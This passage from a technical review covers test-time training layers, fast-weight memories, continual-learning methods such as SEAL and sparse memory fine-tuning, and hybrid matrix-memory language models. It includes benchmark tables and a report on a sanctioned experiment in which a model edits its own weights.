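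- **Queries aren't needed.** Models that read the memory with the key instead of the query do about as well.

| Version | LaCT, text perplexity | LaCT, image quality (dB) | ViTTT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Liu and colleagues explain these results by rewriting the memory as linear attention. The simplest case is a network $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where φ stands for the hidden layers and only the final matrix *W* changes. LaCT's inner loss is $-\langle f(k), v\rangle$, the same kind that leads to the additive write. One gradient step and one read then give

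$$W_1 = W_0 + \eta\, v\, \phi(k)^\top, \qquad o = W_1 \phi(q) = W_0 \phi(q) + \eta\, v \left(\phi(k)^\top \phi(q)\right).$$

The last term is the value multiplied by the dot product of a transformed key and a transformed query, which is what linear attention computes. Suppose φ has two units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and *W* starts at (0, 0). Storing the value 0.8 under the key 1 with η = 0.5 changes *W* to (0.4, 0). A query of 1 then returns 0.4, while a query of −1 returns 0 because the dot product of φ(1) = (1, 0) and φ(−1) = (0, 1) is 0.

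If the hidden layers change as well, the result after *t* tokens has the same form:

$$o_t = \left(W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} g_i\, \phi_i(k_i)^\top\right) \phi_{t+1}(q_t)$$

Here $\phi_i$ denotes the hidden layers just before update *i*, and $g_i$ is −η times the gradient of the loss with respect to the memory's output. Momentum changes only how much each $g_i$ counts. Gradient ascent flips the sign of $g_i$, and the outer loop can learn to flip it back. Reading with the key still works because the hidden layers have changed since the write, so they map the same vector to a different output.

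The rewriting is correct, but it stretches the term "linear attention" when the hidden layers change. Ordinary linear attention computes each key and value from the current token's vector, while here $\phi_i$ and $g_i$ also depend on everything the memory has read before. Liu and colleagues themselves show that the program cannot compute the updates in parallel when the hidden layers change.

### Which designs the analysis covers

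The proofs require one gradient step per input and a final layer that is linear and has no bias (a constant added to the output). Liu and colleagues tested only LaCT and ViTTT. They expect the results to extend to Titans and Atlas, which meet the conditions, but had no code to test them with. The original TTT layers don't fully meet the conditions, because they use a bias and normalize the memory's output.

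Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude TTT-E2E from their analysis. A gradient step on one of its matrices still adds products of two vectors, as in any linear layer. But the vector that replaces the value is an error signal from the whole network's next-token prediction, rather than something computed inside the layer. None of the four experiments tested a loss based on the whole network's prediction.

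For LaCT, the analysis led to a simpler and faster model. Updating only the final layer lowered perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93 and raised the memory layer's speed from 4.3 to 10.6 million tokens per second. Removing the step that rescales the weights after each update allowed a parallel version that processed 30.2 million tokens per second with a perplexity of 16.31. Across the simplified versions, the parallel form was up to 4.0 times as fast as the sequential one. Training the whole model was only 1.19 times as fast as before, because the memory layer is a small part of the work.

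Liu and colleagues then removed the other additions one by one until only plain linear attention remained. Its perplexity was 16.80, about 2% worse than the original LaCT and 5% worse than the best simplified version. The elaborate inner loop therefore adds little to LaCT's language modeling. These experiments didn't include needle tests, where the extra parts might matter more.

### Replies to the argument

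Linear attention is itself an associative memory, so a memory shown to be linear attention can still store information. But the four observations do count against the narrower idea that the model works better when its memory fits the keys and values more accurately.

The outer loop trained the model to use one step, which explains the result on extra steps, as Liu and colleagues also say. Suppose the memory should return 0.4, its answer starts at 0, and each step moves that answer halfway to a target. The outer loop can learn a target of 0.8. One step then gives the correct answer, and a second moves it to 0.6, which is closer to the target but further from the correct answer.

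The mismatch between queries and keys is also weak evidence. Full attention also computes them with separate matrices, and it only needs the right query-key pairs to match more strongly than the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues don't report this measurement for full attention. The result of reading with the key instead of the query is more surprising, although Tandon and colleagues also found that this substitution made almost no difference in LaCT.

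Hu (2026) proves in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* that, for losses like LaCT's, a memory trained by gradient ascent can do exactly the same computation as one trained by gradient descent if the signs of its final weights and of the matrix applied to its output are reversed. Equal performance after retraining with ascent therefore doesn't show that the memory is missing.

Hu also changed the updates in finished TTT-Linear models and measured their perplexity on 100,303 tokens of *War and Peace*:

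| Version | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normal updates | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Memory's current answer removed from the gradient, same step size | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

The models clearly depend on their updates. But TTT-Linear has no attention, so freezing its fast weights cuts off almost all information from earlier text. Freezing the state of a plain linear-attention model would presumably do similar damage, so this result is consistent with both accounts.

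Removing the memory's current answer raised perplexity by less than 3%. This small effect is more informative, because the delta rule needs that answer to replace an old value instead of adding to it. As Hu points out, though, the remaining gradient still depends on the memory's state, and the test text wasn't designed to contain facts that change. Ascent also isn't always harmless, since it reached 70.4% accuracy in a separate toy classifier trained from scratch with plain squared error, compared with 79.5% for descent.

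### Better prediction without better recall

Average loss is a poor measure of recall because an isolated detail affects so few tokens. If a model has completely forgotten a seven-digit number and has to guess it, its total loss on the digits is 7 × ln 10, or about 16. Averaged over 131,072 tokens, that is about 0.0001, a tenth of the difference that Tandon and colleagues consider negligible. Predicting an author's vocabulary slightly better lowers the loss on thousands of tokens, which easily outweighs the forgotten number.

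Saka's experiments on ordinary models fit this account. Cutting the context to a short window lowered scores on eight benchmarks by 6 to 50 points. Updating the weights on the whole document beforehand recovered none of the lost points, even though the same kind of update improved prediction on every book tested. Saka concludes that the updates capture style and vocabulary. These models were not trained for such updates, so the result may not carry over fully to TTT-E2E, but TTT-E2E's needle scores show the same pattern.

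*Modular TTT* (2026) also reports that, in models with 410 million weights, nonlinear memories helped prediction more consistently than retrieval. The simpler inner-product loss was often better for retrieval, but none of the paper's memories matched a Llama-style transformer at precise retrieval.

TTT-E2E probably fails at recall because it is hard to write details into the weights with 128 gradient steps, each averaged over 1,024 tokens, and to read them back. Lack of space is a common explanation for poor recall, but it probably isn't the cause here. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits to store, so a 128K text fits in about 0.28 MB. Lee and colleagues estimate that the fast weights take up 1.3 GB, more than 4,000 times as much. Space limits do matter for small matrix memories. *Double-Take* (2026) cites earlier work showing that recall depends directly on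 the size of the state, and that fixed-size states have fundamental limits on copying.

Gradient descent can store exact details when training rewards it. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) freezes a model's weights and puts a few trainable vectors in front of its input. For each text, at most five gradient steps adjust these vectors so that the model can reproduce the text. The model then has to answer a question about the text using only the vectors, and the outer loop rewards correct answers. In tests with lists of random two-character keys and values, this method stored more pairs than methods that write the same amount of memory without gradients, and extra steps increased its capacity. TTT-E2E lacks both advantages because it passes over each chunk once and its outer loop rewards average prediction instead of correct answers.

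A model can also score low on a needle test because it fails to read out what its memory holds. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested KDA, a relative of Gated DeltaNet. KDA scored 37.2% with the standard prompt and 53.1% with one that gave a better cue. When the program supplied the correct earlier part of the answer at each step, the score rose to 91.9%. This measure is easier because one mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the answer, but the result suggests that the memory held much more than the standard score showed. TTT-E2E may also hold more than its scores suggest. A more sensitive test would compare the probabilities that TTT-E2E and the window-only model give to the correct needle.

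Full attention avoids both problems by keeping every key and value, so many hybrid models retain some of it. Tandon and colleagues' hybrid used full attention in one layer in six and an 8K window in the rest. At 64K tokens, it retrieved 69% of passkeys and 89% of numbers, compared with 13% and 16% for TTT-E2E. At 128K, its scores fell to 21% and 29%, and it retrieved few UUIDs beyond 32K, so a few layers of full attention don't guarantee good recall. Based on the earlier cache-size estimates, such a hybrid would need about 9 GB for a 128K-token text, compared with 40 GB for full attention and 3.8 GB for TTT-E2E.

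A model could also combine weight updates with full attention. At 8K tokens, where attention already covered the whole text, TTT-E2E's updates still lowered the loss by about 0.02. A combined model might keep the updates' better predictions and much of full attention's recall, but Tandon and colleagues report no needle-in-a-haystack tests of one at longer lengths.

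## Keeping what was learned after the context ends

A model loses what it learned through test-time training when its context ends. Behrouz and colleagues attribute this loss to a lack of knowledge transfer from the model's fast-changing parts to its slow-changing ones. In designs such as Titans, the outer loop provides some of this transfer by adjusting the memory's starting values, but only during training.

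The Hope paper compares this to how the brain makes memories last. A quick process stabilizes a new memory soon after learning, and a slower one replays it later, partly during sleep. Hope imitates only the quick process. Most systems that make lasting changes work more like the slower one, because they learn in a separate round after the model has read something.

### Why saving the fast weights isn't enough

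Fast weights saved at the end of a session would hold passing details along with useful ones. Lasting memory requires selecting what to keep and storing it in weights that the model will use for other texts, without damaging the model's existing abilities.

Many systems make the change with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a trained matrix *W* alone and learns two thin matrices whose product adds to it:

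$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and *B* has 16 columns, the two thin matrices together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. The program can merge their product into *W*, so that later updates build on it, or keep the two matrices as a separate adapter that it loads only for one user.

Merging saves space but risks catastrophic forgetting, and it mixes one user's information with everyone else's. Separate adapters avoid the mixing but need storage. For the 8-billion-weight Llama, adapters of this size on every attention and MLP matrix take about 84 MB per user, compared with 16 GB for a full copy of the model. New updates can still overwrite older information in each user's adapter.

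### SEAL: training on self-written text

SEAL is a method for choosing the training material. The model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications, and a program trains a LoRA adapter on that text. The model then has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

Zweiger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the model which kinds of text work. In each round, the model wrote five candidate texts for each of 50 passages. The program trained on every candidate three times with different random seeds and kept the one that led to the most correct answers. The model then trained on the 50 winners, so it became more likely to write similar text. A round took 750 small training runs, or about six hours on two H100s. After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B reached these accuracies on questions about new passages:

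| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helps. With single passages, nearly half of SEAL's gain comes from training on restatements of the content, and the rest comes from reinforcement learning. SEAL's lead over training on text written by GPT-4.1 is only about seven questions out of 974 for single passages, but it is more convincing for 200 passages.

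The last column describes one training run on all the passages, so it gives little evidence about repeated updates. Zweiger and colleagues tested those separately on a sequence of eight passages. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, although the model didn't collapse. The reinforcement learning didn't reward the model for keeping old knowledge, and the researchers suggest adding a penalty for losing it. A harder problem is that the method needs questions with known answers for each passage, and ordinary conversations don't include those.

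SEAL's choices are also narrower than "self-adapting" suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, but SEAL keeps the update procedure fixed. When the researchers let a model write its own template for the training text, its template worked almost as well as the best human-written one.

### A model that edits its weights with code

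Fan and colleagues removed the fixed update procedure. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to math problems and a Python session. The model could replace any weights except those of the input embedding, the final normalization and the output layer. The session blocked gradients and optimizers, so the model had to work out every change itself. It could run itself up to 20 times to inspect its internal vectors or compare its answers with and without an edit.

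Before the model submitted an edit, the program tested it on 256 practice problems that the session couldn't access. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit or withdraw. In eight sessions it withdrew five times, three of them because its own tests had rejected everything it tried. The researchers then tested the three submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each:

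| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Change on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 recurrent layers | +2.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 2 | Weakened or reversed one direction in the last layer's output | +6.6 points | +4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 recurrent layers | +2.5 points | +6.6 points |

The best edit, to the time-step bias, raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain far too large to be chance. This bias helps set how quickly the Gated DeltaNet layers forget. According to the model's explanation, raising it makes them forget faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, which probably explains most of the gain. The edit therefore made the model better at finishing its answers but gave it no new knowledge. It would be useful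 to compare this with a person trying a few values for the same bias, who might have found the edit too.

Fan and colleagues also say, correctly, that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, but the edits don't build on each other. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. Session 8's edit did worse than session 2's on the reserved problems but still replaced it. If the program had kept the edit that did best on those problems, the final gain would have been 4.0 points.

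Smaller models from the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion-weight model withdrew its edits after they reduced its accuracy to 0%, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%.

The largest model also partly repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had replaced eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. Its repair raised accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The damage was easy to spot, because the largest weight in that matrix was 1,397 times the typical one. The model found the right matrix but also changed 19 undamaged ones. If it had made only its change to the damaged matrix, accuracy would have reached 55.0%.

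### Writing twenty facts in a row

To last for months, a memory has to survive many successive updates to the same weights. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and wrote twenty of them into Qwen3-4B one at a time, merging the LoRA update into the model after each one.

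The experiment compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two formats, and the other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After twenty facts had been written into the weights one at a time, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. For a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

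Surprisingly, a fact's survival depended on how the researchers trained the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had trained the fact itself. The table shows accuracy on one fact after ten more writes:

| Training data for the fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training on one repeated sentence may teach the model to bring up that sentence whatever the question is. In the repeated-statement runs, O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts about which the model could no longer answer any question. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained a fact from later in the sequence. Yet the model kept a median of 69% of the log-probability increase that the original write had given to the old fact's statement. They therefore suggest that the model may have lost access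 to the fact without erasing it. They also note that repeated statements change the weights more, which could explain part of the difference.

Even the better method, writing with varied examples, considerably weakened the model's other abilities. After twenty writes, its accuracy on 100 unrelated problems in math, general knowledge and following a format had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. Pushing successive LoRA updates into separate directions didn't clearly help the model keep the facts. Accuracy on the harder questions rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, perhaps because the updates already barely overlapped.

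### Updating only a few memory slots

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old material into each new round of training. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object that the amount to replay keeps growing as the model gains experience. They instead store each new fact in a small set of weights that the model rarely uses for anything else.

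They replaced one MLP in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each have a trained key and value. For each token, the layer finds the 32 keys that best match each of four queries and mixes their values. Sparse memory fine-tuning changes only the values in slots that the new material uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. The score for slot *i* is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}$$

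where $c_i$ counts how often the new batch uses the slot, *N* is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those that use it. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the new batch's lookups. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that appears in 9 of them scores 0.046, while one that appears in 999 scores 0.00001. The program would update the rarer slot and leave the common one alone, since the model may need it for grammar or general knowledge.

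Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using paraphrases of each. Its score on a different set of questions, NaturalQuestions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, but only 11% after sparse fine-tuning, which updated 500 slots at a time and taught the new facts at least as well. Part of the advantage came from using a different optimizer for sparse fine-tuning, but the sparse method still caused less forgetting when every method used the same one.

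This is the most promising result on forgetting, but the questions mainly tested recall. O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether their models could apply facts and combine them with other knowledge, and training on repeated statements did badly on those tests. The original method also requires a model pretrained with a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that are already trained and still reports little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught the models less and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning.

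### Engram's plan for models that are always training

Jessy Lin, the first author of the sparse-memory paper, is now a co-founder of Engram, a company that wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights. She and co-founder Dan Biderman say in *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, that Engram trains a separate model for each team, mostly with adapters. It works with companies such as Notion, Microsoft and Harvey, whose products hold years of documents and conversations. Lin and Biderman imagine that everyone will eventually have their own model that is always training. Lin argues that one shared model can't do this because much of what people want it to learn is private or conflicts with what others want.

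The plan leaves some information outside the weights. Biderman says the hard task is deciding what the model should internalize, and that constantly changing facts are difficult to store in weights. Very frequent updates would also take a lot of computing with published methods. SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to train on and test one candidate edit for a 7-billion-weight model. At that speed, updating one person's model every minute would keep two H100s busy at least half the time. Skipping the test would save some of that time, but harmful updates would go undetected.

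Engram's main claim is that training knowledge into a model saves tokens. Biderman says a model can answer some questions within 100 tokens when the best frontier models would use 100,000. *Engram* (Cheng, 2026), a page from the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, says the company's models match or outperform frontier systems with as little as 1% to 10% of the tokens. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram* adds that they answer more accurately than agents that retrieve documents. Investors stand to gain from such claims, and outsiders would need the questions, scores and training costs to check them.

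The computation used for training could cancel much of the saving. Suppose a team produces 10 million tokens a day, and the program writes and trains on ten rewritten versions of them. If writing a token takes as much computation as reading one, and training on it takes three times as much, the whole process takes as much as reading 400 million tokens. At Biderman's figures, the team would have to ask about 4,000 such questions a day to break even. If only a tenth of the material were worth learning, 400 questions would be enough, so the saving depends heavily on choosing what to keep.

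The founders' published research supports parts of the plan. According to KBEW 98 Country, chief technology officer Sabri Eyuboglu created Cartridges, which turns a large body of documents into a small reusable memory, and Lin developed Active Reading, which trains models to study material deeply. The sparse-memory paper used Active Reading to prepare its documents. But its experiments used a small model and at most a few thousand pieces of text, far from a personal model that keeps learning for years.

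### Comparison with notes, retrieval and long contexts

A system can also remember by saving text and putting the relevant parts back into the prompt. The text rarely takes up too much storage. Kfir and Kfir estimate that a year of conversation with an assistant takes up 49 MB as text, less than the 84 MB adapter described earlier. Saving new text doesn't overwrite older text, and a user can read, correct or delete what was saved. But the system has to find the right passage, and the model has to read it again each time.

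O'Neill and colleagues provide the clearest direct comparison, using questions that require applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge:

| Model | Where the fact was | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| After twenty writes | Weights only | 46% |
| After twenty writes | Weights and prompt | 77% |
| After twenty writes | Prompt only, with a fact not written before | 74% |
| Original | Prompt only, with the same unwritten facts | 83% |

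Supplying facts as text in the prompt clearly works better here than updating the weights. The weight updates even made the model worse at using facts in its prompt, as the last two rows show. The comparison favors text, though, because the researchers always supplied the right fact. A real system has to search for it or include the whole history, and small models handle long histories badly, as the original models' low scores in the *Select-TTT* experiments showed.

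Weight updates may be more useful for skills than for facts. Zweiger and colleagues gave a 1-billion-weight Llama model eight visual puzzles, each with a few solved examples. With the examples only in its prompt, the model solved none of them. When it chose its own settings for training on the examples, 72.5% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 100% for the best settings designed by people. However, the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve after such training, which biased the test toward weight updates. In Hope's continual-learning tests, changing weights also worked better than learning only from the prompt.

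Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call retrieval a natural solution for facts today, but doubt that it would work well for reasoning and coding, where it is harder to look up the right past experience. Biderman likewise expects notes and trained memory to work together. A good test would give several months of work to three versions of the same coding agent, one with notes, one with lasting weight updates, and one with both. If all three had the same total computing budget, including training, comparing their success on later tasks would show whether the updates add anything that good notes don't.

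## How large the tests have been, and which designs are in use

A useful coding agent needs a much larger model than the ones in most of these experiments. The table shows the largest language model that researchers have pretrained with each main design. For comparison, the last row shows DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

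| Design | Weights | Training tokens | Longest texts | Official code | Tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 32K | Yes | Several groups trained them as a baseline |
| Titans | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 10 million | No | Partial, on at most 512 tokens |
| LaCT | 3 billion | 164 billion | 128K | Yes | Yes, including this largest run |
| TTT-E2E | 3 billion | 164 billion | 128K | Yes | None known |
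| Hope | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 10 million | No | Small versions only |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 1 million | Yes | In public use |

The 10-million-token texts are from BABILong and are mostly filler. Tandon and colleagues did the LaCT run with the most text, using the designers' code. OpenTitans' *Memory-Augmented Sequence Models in Pytorch* provides unofficial code for Titans-type models, but working code doesn't confirm the original scores.

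Some experiments used larger models. The largest model tested with In-Place TTT had 14 billion weights, and the largest with Hope-Attention had 8 billion, but both were built from transformers that had already been trained. Zhang and colleagues also used LaCT in a 14-billion-weight model that generates video.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights, 49 billion, for each token. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per token for each weight in use. By that estimate, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 3,300 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of the same size as the largest TTT-E2E model on the same amount of text.

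### Why small tests can mislead

Tandon and colleagues studied how TTT-E2E's lead over full attention changes with more training. They trained models of five sizes, from 125 million to 3 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight, the amount recommended by the 2022 Chinchilla study. In another series, they kept the size at 760 million weights and used up to five times as much text. They measured loss on web text at a context length of 8K tokens and, after further training, on books at 32K.

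The lead shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights and as the training text grew to about 48 billion tokens. Beyond those points it roughly leveled off, though it still shrank slightly with model size. Gated DeltaNet followed the same pattern.

Tandon and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that TTT-E2E and Gated DeltaNet are both recurrent networks with a fixed-size state, and may therefore respond similarly to extra training. The other is that transformers do especially badly with too little training, so a small test makes any recurrent competitor look good. Only the second explains why the two designs' lead over transformers shrinks.

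The TTT-E2E paper predicts that in large production runs, the method will improve with extra computation at the same rate as full attention, which would preserve its lead. The prediction is reasonable, but it rests on a narrow range of data. Only two of the five model sizes are above 760 million weights, and the longest run in the other series used only about 76 billion tokens.

The trend also depends on the training data. With an older dataset, SlimPajama, the lead kept shrinking slightly after 48 billion tokens. Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, increased the 3-billion-weight model's lead by about 0.01. That is large compared with TTT-E2E's lead of about 0.02 in the 760-million-weight comparison.

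*Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) found a similar pattern in very small models. The researchers compared Gated DeltaNet with attention while increasing the length of the vectors inside the layers:

| Vector length | Gated DeltaNet's lead in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2.79 |
| 256 | 2.55 |
| 512 | 1.12 |
| 1,024 | −0.10 |

At the largest size, attention was slightly better. The researchers conclude that forgetting and the delta rule help most when attention has little capacity.

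This matters for Titans because the original Titans language models were all in the size range where TTT-E2E's lead was still shrinking. Models with the Titans memory had about 21% lower WikiText perplexity than the transformer at 760 million weights, and 16% lower in later models with 1.3 billion weights.

The weak transformer baseline may matter even more. In the shorter Hope paper, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights had a perplexity of 18.53, compared with 15.60 for Titans. Loo and colleagues' transformer reached 15.0 with the same number of weights and training tokens as that Titans model. The groups may have used different data and settings, so this doesn't show that attention beats Titans. But the difference between the two transformers is larger than Titans' lead over the weaker one.

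### Abilities that the tests leave out

Tandon and colleagues tested only base models, which are trained to continue text. They left out instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. As they point out, models usually write long outputs only after these stages, so their test of continuing books for 8K tokens is a limited substitute for testing such outputs.

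Both stages could change how well TTT-E2E works. A model that reasons at length would train on its own reasoning, including its mistakes. An agent would also train on the error messages, program logs and web pages that its tools return. The outer loop prepared TTT-E2E for web text and books, and updates that help it predict the next page of a novel may not help it fix a program.

The main papers on TTT layers, Titans, TTT-E2E and Hope report no tests of tool use or of agents working for hours. The nearest evidence comes from tests of converted models, such as the questions about chat histories in *Select-TTT*. These test whether a model can use a long record, but not whether it can act on what it remembers and recover from errors.

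### Matrix memories in large models

Matrix memories have passed this stage. Companies have trained large hybrid models that include them, refined those models with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and released the results. The table shows how many layers of each kind some of these models have.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Matrix-memory layers | Full-attention layers |
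|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | 56 billion | 56 billion | 54 (Mamba 2) | 10 |
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | 3 billion | 36 (Gated DeltaNet) | 12 |
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion | 3 billion | 20 (KDA) | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 48 (Gated DeltaNet) | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 (KDA) | 24 |

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) is Gated DeltaNet with a separate forgetting rate for each channel of the memory. The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed it and compared a hybrid of KDA and full attention with full attention alone, using the same training recipe. According to *Kimi Linear*, the hybrid did better on short and long texts and in reinforcement learning. It also needed up to 75% less memory for its cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

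Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses nearly the same proportions in a model with 58 times as many weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the layers use full attention in the median hybrid among seven models from 2026. K3 was close to the best closed models when it came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that only Claude Fable 5 scored higher on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by agents. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that K3 scored 42 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, compared with 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35 for Claude Fable 5. Claude's score may be too low, because a fallback took over on 35% of the tasks.

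These results show that matrix memories can work in a leading model, but not how much they contribute. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says K3 makes about 2.5 times better use of training computation than its predecessor, K2. That figure combines the effect of KDA with those of a new way of connecting layers, more experts, and better data and training.

NVIDIA has also built larger successors to Nemotron-H. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights, trained on 25 trillion tokens, that produces up to 2.2 times as much text per second as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens. With 8K-token inputs and 64K-token outputs, NVIDIA reports 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5, with similar accuracy.

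Part of Ultra's advantage comes from software, because NVIDIA ran Ultra with its own program and the other models with a different one. Ultra's smallest gain is over Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid, with Gated DeltaNet layers. This fits the view that replacing most of the attention layers saves a lot of time, whichever matrix memory takes their place.

The matrix layers in a hybrid may do little long-range recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studied hybrids with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2 and found that full attention does the retrieval, while the matrix layers help build the query that determines what is retrieved. In K3, the full-attention layers have no position information of their own and rely on the matrix layers (KDA) to track word order, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report. The success of these hybrids is therefore weak evidence that a fixed-size memory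 could replace attention altogether.

### Companies that kept or returned to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax switched from a hybrid design to full attention. Its M1 model used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, in seven of every eight layers. Its successor M2, which has 230 billion weights according to LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025), uses full attention in all 62 layers. In *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, MiniMax (2025) says that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it clearly beats full attention in a production system. The company's earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning.

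Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* adds that MiniMax also tested a hybrid with sliding-window attention and decided against it. This was a decision about a full-scale product, trained on 29.2 trillion tokens. MiniMax's experience conflicts with Moonshot's, but M1's Lightning Attention writes additively, without a delta rule, so its weaknesses may not apply to KDA.

For its next model, M3, MiniMax announced a sparse attention method, which saves work by using only selected parts of the model's cache. According to company figures reported in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), reading is 9.7 times as fast and writing 15.6 times as fast at a million tokens.

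DeepSeek-V4 also keeps attention but compresses the cache. Some layers merge the keys and values of neighboring tokens, then attend to only part of the result. Others merge many more tokens and attend to the whole result. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 10% as much cache and 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2. Such savings weaken the practical case for weight updates, since long contexts then need much less memory and computation without a second training loop.

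### No known large release with a deeper memory

No company is known to have released a large language model whose memory is a multilayer network trained by gradient descent as the model processes text. Every hybrid in the table above uses a single matrix per attention head instead. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the cost of pretraining multilayer designs from scratch. Slow training and poor recall are probably reasons too.

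Serving many users adds another problem. Requests to a coding agent often begin with the same long text, so companies save the model's state after it reads that text and reuse the state for later requests. This is called prefix caching. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 when the saved state covers them, and reports that it covers more than 90% of tokens in coding work. At 90%, the average price would be $0.57 per million.

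Full attention makes such reuse easy, because the first part of a saved cache is also the correct cache for the first part of the text. A memory that rewrites itself has to be saved separately at every point where another request might branch off. Moonshot had to write new software to do this for KDA. By the earlier estimate, each saved copy for the 3-billion-weight TTT-E2E model would take about 3.8 GB, including the attention window.

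TTT-E2E is easier to run than a matrix memory in one way. Its fast weights are ordinary MLPs, so standard software can split them across several processors, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet need custom code to run efficiently.

A fair large-scale test of a deeper memory could copy the setup in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), which compared Mamba 2, KDA and its own design in hybrids trained on 300 billion tokens. Each hybrid had 31.6 billion weights, with 3.2 billion in use for each token. Only the memory's update rule changed, while the attention layers, memory size and training recipe stayed the same. Adding Titans or a TTT layer, along with a full-attention model, would show whether a deeper memory is worth the extra training compute at a more realistic size.

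Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't rule out that one of these models already uses such a memory. Google researchers designed Titans and Hope, but there is no public evidence that a Gemini model uses either.

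## Whether such memory would change the pace of AI capabilities

Language models that remember by changing their own weights could speed up AI progress in three ways. They could process long texts with less computation, gain more capability from the same amount of training computation, or keep learning as they work over a period of months. Demonstrating each effect would require a different kind of evidence.

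| Possible effect | Evidence it would need | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper long contexts | Lower total cost than current hybrids for the same success on real tasks | TTT-E2E reads 128K tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention but recalls details badly |
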